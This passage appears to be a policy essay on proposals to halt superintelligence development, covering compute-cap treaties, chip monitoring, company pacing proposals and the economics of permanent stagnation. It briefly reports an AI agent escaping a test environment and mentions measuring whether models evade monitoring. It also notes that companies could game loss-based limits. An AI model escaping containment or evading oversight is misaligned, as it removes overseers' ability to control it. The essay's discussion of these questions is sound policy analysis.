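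The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and could use only approved methods, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site.

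| Size of training run | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Rough cost of the chips at 2025 prices | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 | $900 million | California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | $90 million | Aguirre, as a possible danger line |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | $9 million | Scher and colleagues, as the level above which training is illegal |
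| 10²² | 3 | $90,000 | Scher and colleagues, as the level above which training needs approval |

The treaty's cap would make it illegal to train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. But companies could go on selling the models they already had. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares also say people could keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars. They would exempt medical AI as long as it had proper oversight and stayed narrow. Although they make an exception for superintelligence, they are not generally fond of regulation. They think, for example, that America's drug regulator kills far more people by delaying medicines than it saves by keeping dangerous ones off the market.

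### Finding hidden chips and stopping cheats

Intelligence agencies and police would have to locate the chips that companies have already bought. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Monitoring only new chips would not be enough, even if they soon outnumbered the old ones, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s and inspectors found 99% of them, the missing 100,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a month.

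Nearly every capable country would also have to join a halt. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, some other country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside it. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

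That threat is credible against a small country but much less so against a nuclear power. If China or the United States bombed the other's secret project, it could start a nuclear war. So each would have to rely mainly on the other's fear of losing control of a superintelligence.

Existing chips also make it easier to leave the treaty openly. A country that expelled the inspectors could start a forbidden training run almost at once. If the coalition had destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, the country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving others time to respond. Scher and colleagues propose keeping the chips so that people can still use today's AI. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest building off switches into chips so that regulators could shut down a data centre in an emergency, though they admit there might be no warning before it was too late.

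### How better methods weaken a cap

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁴ operations, and better methods cut the computation needed for any given ability to a third each year. After five years, the same ability would take 1/243 as much computation. A developer could then stay within the cap and train a model that would have needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations when the treaty began, which is the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent.

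The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, which makes an enormous difference over several years. The last row of this table assumes that AI doubles the pace to a threefold improvement every six months.

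| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Needed after five years for what now takes 10²⁴ operations | Time until it takes less than 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 5 × 10²² | 7.8 years |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²¹ | 4.2 years |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2.8 years |
| 9-fold | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 years |

The limit on unmonitored chips would become less effective too. Sixteen H100s can perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, so at first someone cheating would need five years to train a model at the cap. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about two months.

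Recent disclosures suggest that limits based on training compute already miss some of the most capable models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released this year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some with far fewer. They include models that were among the most capable in the world. He credited much of the recent progress to better methods, and expected it to speed up as AI takes over more of the research. He also said that a threshold of 10²⁶ had left the attack on Hugging Face outside the scope of regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that laws start at 10²⁵ instead, though it expects this to cover more of its own models than most rivals'.

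In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN considers this very bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring chips. Some plans would let researchers publish better training methods because they assume inspectors will watch every data centre large enough to use them. If much smaller data centres are enough, a secret project is easier and a pause cannot last as long. Vladimir Nesov replies that McCandlish spoke only of most models, so the strongest may have needed more computation. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that this year's improvements have cut the requirement by a factor of three. Copying it would then still take about 10²⁶ operations, which is too much for a small hidden site. But if methods kept improving at the same rate, it would take only about 10²⁵ two years later.

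Progress might slow under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that much of the measured gain in efficiency appears only in large training runs, and that small models have improved far more slowly. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. A ban on large runs would therefore hold back some of the discoveries that would undermine it, but probably not all of them, since people can test many ideas on small models.

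### Why some proposals restrict research as well

Governments could lower the cap every year. To keep pace with a threefold annual improvement, a cap of 10²⁴ would have to fall below 10²² in just over four years, and inspectors would then have to look for groups of three chips. Scher and colleagues would instead ban research on more capable general AI and on ways to evade the inspectors, while keeping narrow tools such as self-driving cars legal. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep inspections limited to data centres.

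The ban also has to guard against sudden advances. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven when it appeared in 2017. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computation that a cap on training would hardly affect it.

Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. This would intrude on the researchers but leave almost everybody else alone. However, the forbidden work would be hard to define. A mathematician who finds a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers may speed up AI training without meaning to, and a study of how a model reasons can help its developers improve it.

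The larger difficulty is that people no longer do all the research. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate much of AI development, because afterwards governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic suggests this point may be near or already past. A treaty signed in 2027 might have to prevent companies from using their current models for AI research. Inspectors would then have to examine what customers ask the models to do, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

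### Surveillance and the vulnerable world

Bostrom describes a general form of this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. People have mostly drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they change how they govern the world. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's output for over a decade.

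In Bostrom's account, the world is vulnerable because governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, states can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, somebody soon would. One remedy he considers, without endorsing it outright, is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device that records sound and video. AI would screen the recordings and alert officers to anyone who seemed to be making a weapon.

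A halt to AI wouldn't require monitoring people's homes while dangerous training still took thousands of chips, because governments could watch the data centres instead. But a good gaming computer can perform about 2 × 10²¹ training operations in a year. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, then in roughly ten years that computer could complete a task that now takes 10²⁶ operations, leaving aside the limits of its memory. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their research ban is meant to stop methods from improving that far. It would take some freedom from a few people to spare everyone else a great deal of surveillance.

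One objection is that people can often defend themselves against a dangerous technology without watching everybody. Vaccines and better protective equipment, for example, would reduce the threat from engineered diseases whether or not the police caught those who made them, and faster research might produce these defences sooner. Scher and colleagues reply that defence may come too late or cost much more than attack, and that a superintelligence could invent weapons nobody has thought of, though their argument needs only one such weapon.

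Another objection is that a government strong enough to prevent every disaster would be strong enough to rule as a tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government would make lasting tyranny more likely, because freer and richer countries weakened past tyrannies. People could flee to those countries or see from their example that life could be better. Rival governments can also correct one another's mistakes. If a world authority banned a harmless technology that would have prevented a plague, no other country could develop it.

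Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, but think the risk of tyranny is greater without it. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such a system is coming soon, but for someone who thinks it is a century away, the treaty would create a real danger now to avoid a remote one. It is also a reason to prefer narrow monitoring, such as inspections of data centres by teams from rival countries, to anything resembling Bostrom's panopticon.

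### What companies have offered

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The two executives also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. They pointed out that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment.

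They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and the logarithm of perplexity is called the loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's figures. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought the idea much better than counting computation alone. If a company finds a more efficient training method, it can train a better model under a cap on computation, but under a cap on perplexity it only reaches the cap sooner.

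Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He also identified three drawbacks, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes in detail. The most important is that loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not what it learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a general index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

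Kaplan also objects that companies could respond by adjusting their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. He adds that they could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people want. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52% as fast* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models that anyone can download, ability at a fixed perplexity still rose about half as fast as the ability of the best models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies' models, ten years under such a limit would still bring about five years' worth of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result would carry over, and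 the figure could be higher if companies moved their money into the stages of training that the limit did not cover.

Along with loss, Kaplan would measure how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, because only people inside can examine unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations much the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Dario Amodei has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a model before using it to develop a stronger one. In late November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks.

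These offers begin to address detection, and the companies give something up by delaying. But a company that can end its own pause at will has not agreed to stop. Even an agreement among all the leading companies would need government backing to bind new ones.

### What governments have put in writing

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to stop developing it. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios (September 2026) reported that Washington had announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The channel could help if an AI agent attacked a foreign network and the victim mistook the attack for an act of war.

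When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they both saw a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. It would have been a small extension of a commitment from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published that earlier commitment.

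None of this limits how capable AI may become. Both countries could keep a promise to involve a person in military decisions and still race without restraint to build superintelligence, with an officer approving each strike. But arms control has often begun with modest steps. The Soviet Union and the United States set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear weapons in 1972. Scher and colleagues likewise propose starting with openness and confidence-building, and concede that there was no political will for their full treaty at the time of writing.

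### Slowing down, pausing and stopping for good

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of American adults agreed with the title, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. But someone could think AI is developing too fast and want only better safety tests, or a few more years for workers to adjust.

A 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute asked about superintelligence more directly. About 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, which may have influenced how it framed the questions. The figure also combines people who want to wait with people who want a permanent ban, so we can't tell how many would accept a world that never built superintelligence.

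Few of the best-known advocates of a halt ask for a permanent one. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 that called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Scher and colleagues look forward to superintelligence that benefits humanity "when eventually developed". Yudkowsky and Soares are more guarded. They write that if people want its benefits, they will have to find a way through the transition that doesn't kill everyone, which leaves open whether people should attempt it. All of them are in effect asking for a very long pause, whereas Aguirre allows for the possibility of never building it.

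The length of a pause would depend on the conditions for ending it. Scher and colleagues suggest several, including a field of alignment research with years of success, agreement among experts that its methods would work on a superintelligence, and a single internationally monitored project to build one. The second condition may be impossible to meet with confidence. Researchers could test their methods on permitted models, but a method that controls a weak system may fail on a much stronger one. Nobody could legally build the stronger system to check. The ban on research could also block some experiments that alignment researchers need.

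A pause could last much longer than its supporters intended. The draft treaty begins with the United States and China in charge, and either might refuse to lift the restrictions if it expected the other to benefit more. The pause could also end too early. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project abroad might have to either risk its success or take the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

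## What stagnation is, and what it would be like

If nobody ever lifted a pause on AI, humanity might keep control of the Earth but stay near its present level of technology forever. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calls this permanent stagnation and puts it in the same category as human extinction. His classification depends on the idea of technological maturity, a state in which productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. A mature civilisation could presumably settle other solar systems with self-replicating machines and run human minds on computers.

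| Class of existential catastrophe | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity | An engineered plague kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A world government forbids new research for ever |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of its potential and that nobody can put right | Machines that feel nothing replace people |
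| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | Hostile aliens arrive |

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include machines. His classes therefore don't sort outcomes by who is dominant. People could rule the Earth forever and still suffer an existential catastrophe in his sense, while a takeover by conscious machines that went on to flourish might not count as one.

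### Three forms of permanent stagnation

Bostrom distinguishes three ways humanity could survive without reaching maturity, two of which involve collapse. In an unrecovered collapse, civilisation loses much of its technology and never gets it back. A case for this scenario has to explain why the survivors couldn't rebuild, since they would have thousands of years to try. In a recurrent collapse, they do rebuild, but civilisation falls again each time. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every new civilisation but too weak to kill everyone, and no civilisation could learn to avoid it. Such a cycle is unlikely to last. If each round had a 10% chance of ending in either extinction or lasting recovery, the chance of the cycle lasting 50 rounds would be about 0.5%.

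The third form is a plateau, in which progress levels off, perhaps above today's level but far below maturity. An endless halt could lead to this. In his earlier essay on humanity's future, Bostrom doubted that people would ever choose a permanent plateau. Enough of them would have to oppose new technology to overcome the forces that drive it. They would have to stop every country and underground group, and their successors would have to keep this up for tens of thousands of years. They would have to do this without tools, such as mind control, that would themselves transform human life. He did think a plateau could last longer than a cycle of collapses, because a very stable government with great powers of surveillance might decide to keep everything as it was.

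### Why Bostrom counts a comfortable plateau as a catastrophe

Bostrom judges a comfortable plateau mainly by counting lives. If Earth supported a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ lives. A mature civilisation that spread through space and ran minds on computers could have at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. That is at least 10³⁶ times as many, so by this count the plateau would lose almost as much as extinction would.

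In his calculation, Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life is worth the same whenever it happens and whether or not the person already exists. He calls this a simplified version of one class of moral theories, and doesn't try to prove it. Someone who thinks people lose nothing by never being born can ignore nearly all of the 10⁵² lives. For that person, a plateau is bad only because of what its inhabitants miss, such as cures for their diseases. The larger figure also depends on minds on computers being conscious, which some theories of consciousness deny.

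Critics see the verdict as a reason to reject the values behind it. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* objects that, under those values, a "peaceful and ecologically balanced paradise" lasting hundreds of millions of years would count as a catastrophe comparable to nuclear war. This describes the calculation accurately, since a billion happy years count for very little in it.

Bostrom offers other reasons to avoid existential catastrophes, but they are stronger reasons to avoid extinction than to avoid a plateau. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the human future as a shared project that includes a more just society, the pursuit of knowledge, and hopes for one's grandchildren. Extinction would end all of this, while a plateau would end only some of the pursuit of knowledge. Bostrom also argues that people may be badly wrong about what is valuable, so they should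 keep their options open. Both a permanent plateau and a superintelligence that nobody could control would close off many options.

Bostrom's argument is an objection to a long pause only if the pause is likely to become permanent or to make some other catastrophe more likely. He writes that a delay of even several million years is brief compared with the time a mature civilisation could last, so by his reckoning we would lose almost nothing from a halt that ended after a thousand years. He also says that the shortest path to maturity may not be the best one, because some technologies might destroy a civilisation that acquired them before it was wise enough.

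### Whether a halt on AI would stop growth

A halt on AI would stop only one technology, and American output per person grew by about 2% a year for well over a century with little help from AI. Chemists, engineers and doctors could continue their research. The main proposals for a halt would also let people keep today's models and develop narrow tools. Even a technology that stops improving can bring growth for decades as firms reorganise around it. American factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories. Poorer countries could also grow by adopting what richer ones already have. Output per person worldwide is roughly a quarter of the American level, so the world economy could grow about fourfold by catching up with America.

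But once firms finish reorganising and countries catch up, lasting growth in output per person depends on new ideas. Economists have found two reasons to expect fewer of them, even if nobody halts AI. Ideas are getting harder to find, and there may soon be fewer people to look for them.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, or how much growth each researcher produces. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by about 6.8% a year, so the industry had to double its research staff about every decade to keep the same pace.

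They found similar declines elsewhere. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for cancer and heart disease. For the United States as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while the growth it produces has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

Some economists question whether research productivity should be measured by percentage growth. A commentary on the paper, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense after 25 doublings. The next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first, so it is unsurprising that it takes more researchers. Measured by the density each researcher adds, research has become far more productive. But people usually measure growth in living standards in percentages. An economy that adds the same amount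 of output every year grows by a smaller percentage each time, and its people may notice the improvement less each year.

The US economy has kept growing partly because a larger share of people work in research and people spend more years in education. Neither the share nor the years can rise forever. In *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Leopold Aschenbrenner highlights an estimate that such temporary sources account for 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth since the 1950s. Without them, only 0.3 points would remain.

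### What happens when there are fewer people to find ideas

The economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, has worked out what a shrinking population would do to growth. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses this equation for the growth of ideas:

Ȧ/A = α × N^λ ÷ A^β

*A* is the stock of ideas, and *Ȧ* is the rate at which people add to it, so *Ȧ/A* is its growth rate. *N* is the number of people who look for ideas, which in this simple model is the whole population. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra people help. When it is 1, doubling the number of people doubles the rate at which they find ideas, and when it is lower, people partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *α* (alpha) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

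Jones takes a value of about 3 for *β* from Bloom and colleagues' results, with *λ* at 1. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, the same number of researchers produces an eighth of the previous growth rate. To keep ideas growing by 1% a year, the number of researchers has to grow by 3% a year. The *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill, give a lower figure, about 2, because MacAskill measures progress by output per person. At that value, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last. A Happier World, a video channel that summarised the book, gives an example in which the number of researchers stays the same and the first doubling takes 10 years, the next 40, then 160 and 640.

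Growth slows but never quite stops if the number of researchers stays constant, but it does stop if the number keeps shrinking. Suppose research effort falls by 1% a year forever. If this year's effort is 1, next year's is 0.99, the year after's is 0.99², and so on. The infinite series sums to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, so all research from now on would equal only 100 years of research at today's level.

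With *β* at 3 and ideas initially growing by 1% a year, that can raise income per person by at most about 59%. Jones puts the limit at 60% to 90% above today's income for a range of plausible values, and at 170% if ideas get no harder to find. He calls this the Empty Planet result, because incomes level off while the population dwindles. At a decline of 1% a year, today's population of 8 billion would fall to about 350,000 after a thousand years.

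Jones does not offer this as a forecast, but the assumption behind it is plausible. A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to replace itself. When Jones wrote, the average in rich countries was 1.7, and China's rate has since fallen to about 1. In the projection MacAskill trusts most, world population peaks soon after the middle of this century and then falls substantially. Groups that have many children might eventually reverse the decline, though their children don't always stay in the group. Jones mentions ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have recently had more than seven children per woman.

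The result could also be too optimistic, because it assumes people never forget an idea. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and Henrich thinks its few thousand people gradually lost skills that a larger population would have kept. They had stopped making bone tools by about 3,500 years ago. Writing protects modern knowledge much better, but some of it, such as how to run a chip factory, depends on experienced people teaching their successors. If a society lost knowledge at a steady rate while its population shrank, its living standards would fall instead of levelling off.

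Waiting too long to respond could make the trap permanent. In a version of Jones's model where parents choose how many children to have, population and income both grow forever if society adopts the policies that are best for everyone early enough. But if growth has already slowed to below about 0.1% a year, even those policies end in a shrinking population, because there is already so much knowledge per person that extra people would add too little.

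### What AI researchers would change

Jones allows that AI could keep living standards rising even as the population falls. AI could do this by adding to *N* in the equation. Engineers can copy an AI researcher as soon as they have a chip to run it on, whereas a human researcher takes about 25 years to raise and train.

The outcome depends greatly on whether AI only assists human researchers or works without them. The table shows the stock of ideas compared with today's, assuming *λ* = 1, *β* = 3 and initial growth of 1% a year before any help from AI.

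| Research effort | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 1% a year | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Stays constant | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | None |
| Grows 3% a year | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 | None |
| People fall 1% a year, but AI makes each of them ten times as productive | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| People fall 1% a year, but independent AI adds a tenth of today's effort, and this grows 5% a year | 1.4 | 2.3 | 11.0 | None |

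A tenfold boost from AI assistants roughly triples income, compared with a 59% rise without the boost. But the assistants need people to work with, so progress still runs out as the population shrinks. In this example, independent AI researchers make slow progress at first but later overtake people with assistants, because the number of AI researchers doesn't depend on how many children people have.

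A halt could therefore cause much wider stagnation than a ban on any other single technology. It might remove the only replacement for the missing human researchers, in medicine and engineering as much as in computing. Governments that wanted the halt to last might also restrict chips and brain research, since progress in either would make the halt easier to break.

The danger is smaller if today's models can already do research by themselves. A halt would stop companies from making them more capable, but not necessarily from running more copies, so the number of AI researchers could keep growing as factories made more chips. Their work in mathematics could presumably continue. But they have done worse at inventing new methods, and in most sciences somebody has to run slow physical experiments, which the equation leaves out. Models that can do research by themselves would also make a halt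 harder to enforce.

### Mill and the case for a stationary economy

Most people who ever lived saw almost no economic growth. A farmer in 1500 used much the same tools as his grandparents and expected his grandchildren to use them too. Rapid change is recent, and it may already have slowed. The channel A Happier World imagines an American who wakes up every 50 years, starting in 1870. In 1920 she finds electricity, cars and telephones, and in 1970 she finds refrigerators, air travel and men on the moon. By the 2020s, in the channel's view, little outside computing and communications has changed as much.

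John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher and economist, gave the classic defence of an economy that has stopped growing. Earlier economists had dreaded the "stationary state", in which population and capital no longer increase. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill wrote that it would probably be a considerable improvement on the England of his day. He disliked a society of "trampling, crushing, elbowing" and thought that rich countries needed fairer distribution more than greater output. He wrote that the best condition for human nature was one in which "while no one is poor, no one desires to be richer". He also wanted to leave some of the Earth wild, because he thought people need solitude and nature.

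Mill expected inventions to continue in the stationary state and finally to save people work, as he thought they should have done all along. If output per hour grew by 1% a year and people took the whole gain as leisure, a 40-hour week would shrink to 20 hours in 70 years. In a technological plateau, the week would stay at 40 hours unless people accepted lower incomes. Mill's argument therefore supports an economy that no longer expands, but not giving up new technology.

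Modern steady-state economists reach a similar position from the limits of the planet. Herman Daly argued in *Steady-State Economics* (1977) that the economy is part of a finite Earth and cannot use ever more energy and materials. He wanted a constant population, a constant stock of goods, limits on resource extraction, and a minimum and maximum income. He distinguished growth, which means getting bigger, from development, which means getting better, and he welcomed development. Supporters of degrowth go further and want rich countries to use less than they do now. According to the forum post *Actually, the problem in the world is that there are too many rich people*, they see low birth rates and shrinking economies as necessary adaptations to environmental limits.

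Daly is right that the use of materials cannot grow for ever, but output can sometimes grow while the use of materials falls. Britain's greenhouse gas emissions within its borders have fallen by about half since 1990, while its economy has grown by more than three-quarters. Some of that fall came from importing goods Britain used to make, and much of the rest from better technology. Without new technology, a stationary society would have to meet its environmental limits by consuming less. It would also keep using up minerals, with no new substitutes when the best deposits ran out.

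### Friedman on growth and tolerance

The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman makes the main case that people would treat one another worse without growth. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), he argues that people judge their living standards against their own past and against other people's. In a growing economy, most people can be better off than they used to be, which makes them less anxious about how they compare with others. Without growth, only the comparison with others is left, and half the population must always be below the middle. People then resist helping outsiders or the poor, because anyone else's gain looks like their own loss.

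Friedman supports this with history. Much of the American South imposed racial segregation by law during and after the hard times of the 1880s and 1890s, while the civil rights laws of the 1960s came during a long boom. The Nazis rose to power in Germany during a depression. But Friedman treats the United States in the 1930s as a great exception, because the worst depression in the country's history led to more generous social policies. China is also a difficult case, because its economy has grown enormously since 1978 but it has not become a democracy.

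This evidence is also mostly about people who expected growth and did not get it. A family that took out a mortgage expecting higher wages is in trouble when wages stop rising, whereas a family that never expected a rise would have borrowed less. Mill's contented citizens might stop comparing themselves with their neighbours after a few generations. Japan is a partial test of a long slowdown. Its output per person has grown by less than 1% a year on average since 1990, yet it has remained a peaceful democracy with little unemployment. But even slow growth has made the Japanese noticeably richer over 35 years, and Japan could keep importing new technology from abroad, which a stagnant world could not do.

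Friedman's argument applies most to the start of a halt. Governments have made promises about pensions and debt that assume growth, and companies have borrowed huge sums because they expect AI to become more capable. If growth slowed, governments would have to break some of those promises or raise taxes, and people would argue about who should bear the loss. If Friedman is right, people would also become less willing to cooperate across borders, and a halt depends on that cooperation.

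### How long stagnation might last

MacAskill fears stagnation partly because it could leave humanity exposed for longer to dangers such as engineered diseases, and partly because it might change people's values. On values, he cites Friedman and adds that the culture that eventually restarted growth might have very different values from today's. In his book he put the chance of stagnation this century at 35%, the most likely of the four futures he considered.

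MacAskill argues that even if stagnation were 90% likely to last only a couple of centuries and 10% likely to last ten thousand years, its expected length would be more than a thousand years. If the shorter case lasts 200 years, the average is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000, or 1,180 years. The unlikely case contributes 1,000 of those years, so the expected length is much longer than the most probable length in this example, which is a couple of centuries.

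Past stagnation was local, and growth continued or began again elsewhere. Between the eighth and twelfth centuries, the biggest libraries in Muslim societies held hundreds of thousands of books, while the biggest in Western Europe held fewer than a thousand. Scientific progress in the Islamic world then slowed, although historians disagree about when and how much. By the eighteenth century, European presses were printing about a billion books, compared with some 50,000 from Ottoman presses. A worldwide stagnation would end if a single country started making progress again, and MacAskill expects that some culture eventually would.

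He gives reasons why this might take a long time. The world increasingly shares one culture, which might turn against science, especially under a world government. A much smaller population would struggle to restart progress even if it wanted to. Having more children would take hundreds of years to make a country richer through new ideas, so people would need another reason to have them. Repeated catastrophes could also interrupt recovery.

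In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, the forecaster elifland (2022) thinks MacAskill is far too pessimistic about stagnation, and puts its chance this century at 5% and its expected length at 600 years. He doubts that the whole world would keep one culture for thousands of years, and he expects that some countries would try human cloning or genetic enhancement before they accepted stagnation. He also suspects that economic statistics miss much of the internet's value, so research may not have become as unproductive as it seems.

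Their largest disagreement is about AI. elifland gave an 80% chance that AI would transform the economy by 2100, and infers from MacAskill's figures that MacAskill gave about 33%. Both treat such a transformation as a way out of stagnation. If AI does not transform the economy, elifland's probability of stagnation rises to 5/20, or 25%, and MacAskill's to 35/67, or about 52%. These higher figures are the better guide to what a halt might do, because a halt that lasted all century would prevent at least the transformation that more capable AI could bring. They are still rough, because neither man was considering a world that stopped developing AI after it had become as useful as it is in 2026.

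A halt might also affect how long stagnation lasted. MacAskill's main hope is that one country would break away and start growing again, but a halt works only if no country can break away. An international authority limited to AI would leave countries free to pursue other sciences, and some might find enough new ideas to keep growing. If its restrictions spread to those sciences, stagnation would be harder to escape.

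## Whether a civilisation that stops developing would be safer

A civilisation that stopped developing would keep the dangers it already had. Nuclear weapons would still exist, and biologists would still know how to alter a virus. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, therefore argued in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky" and that growth leads to safety. People who want to halt AI worry more about technology that nobody has built yet. Both dangers can be real, but they build up differently.

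### How small risks add up

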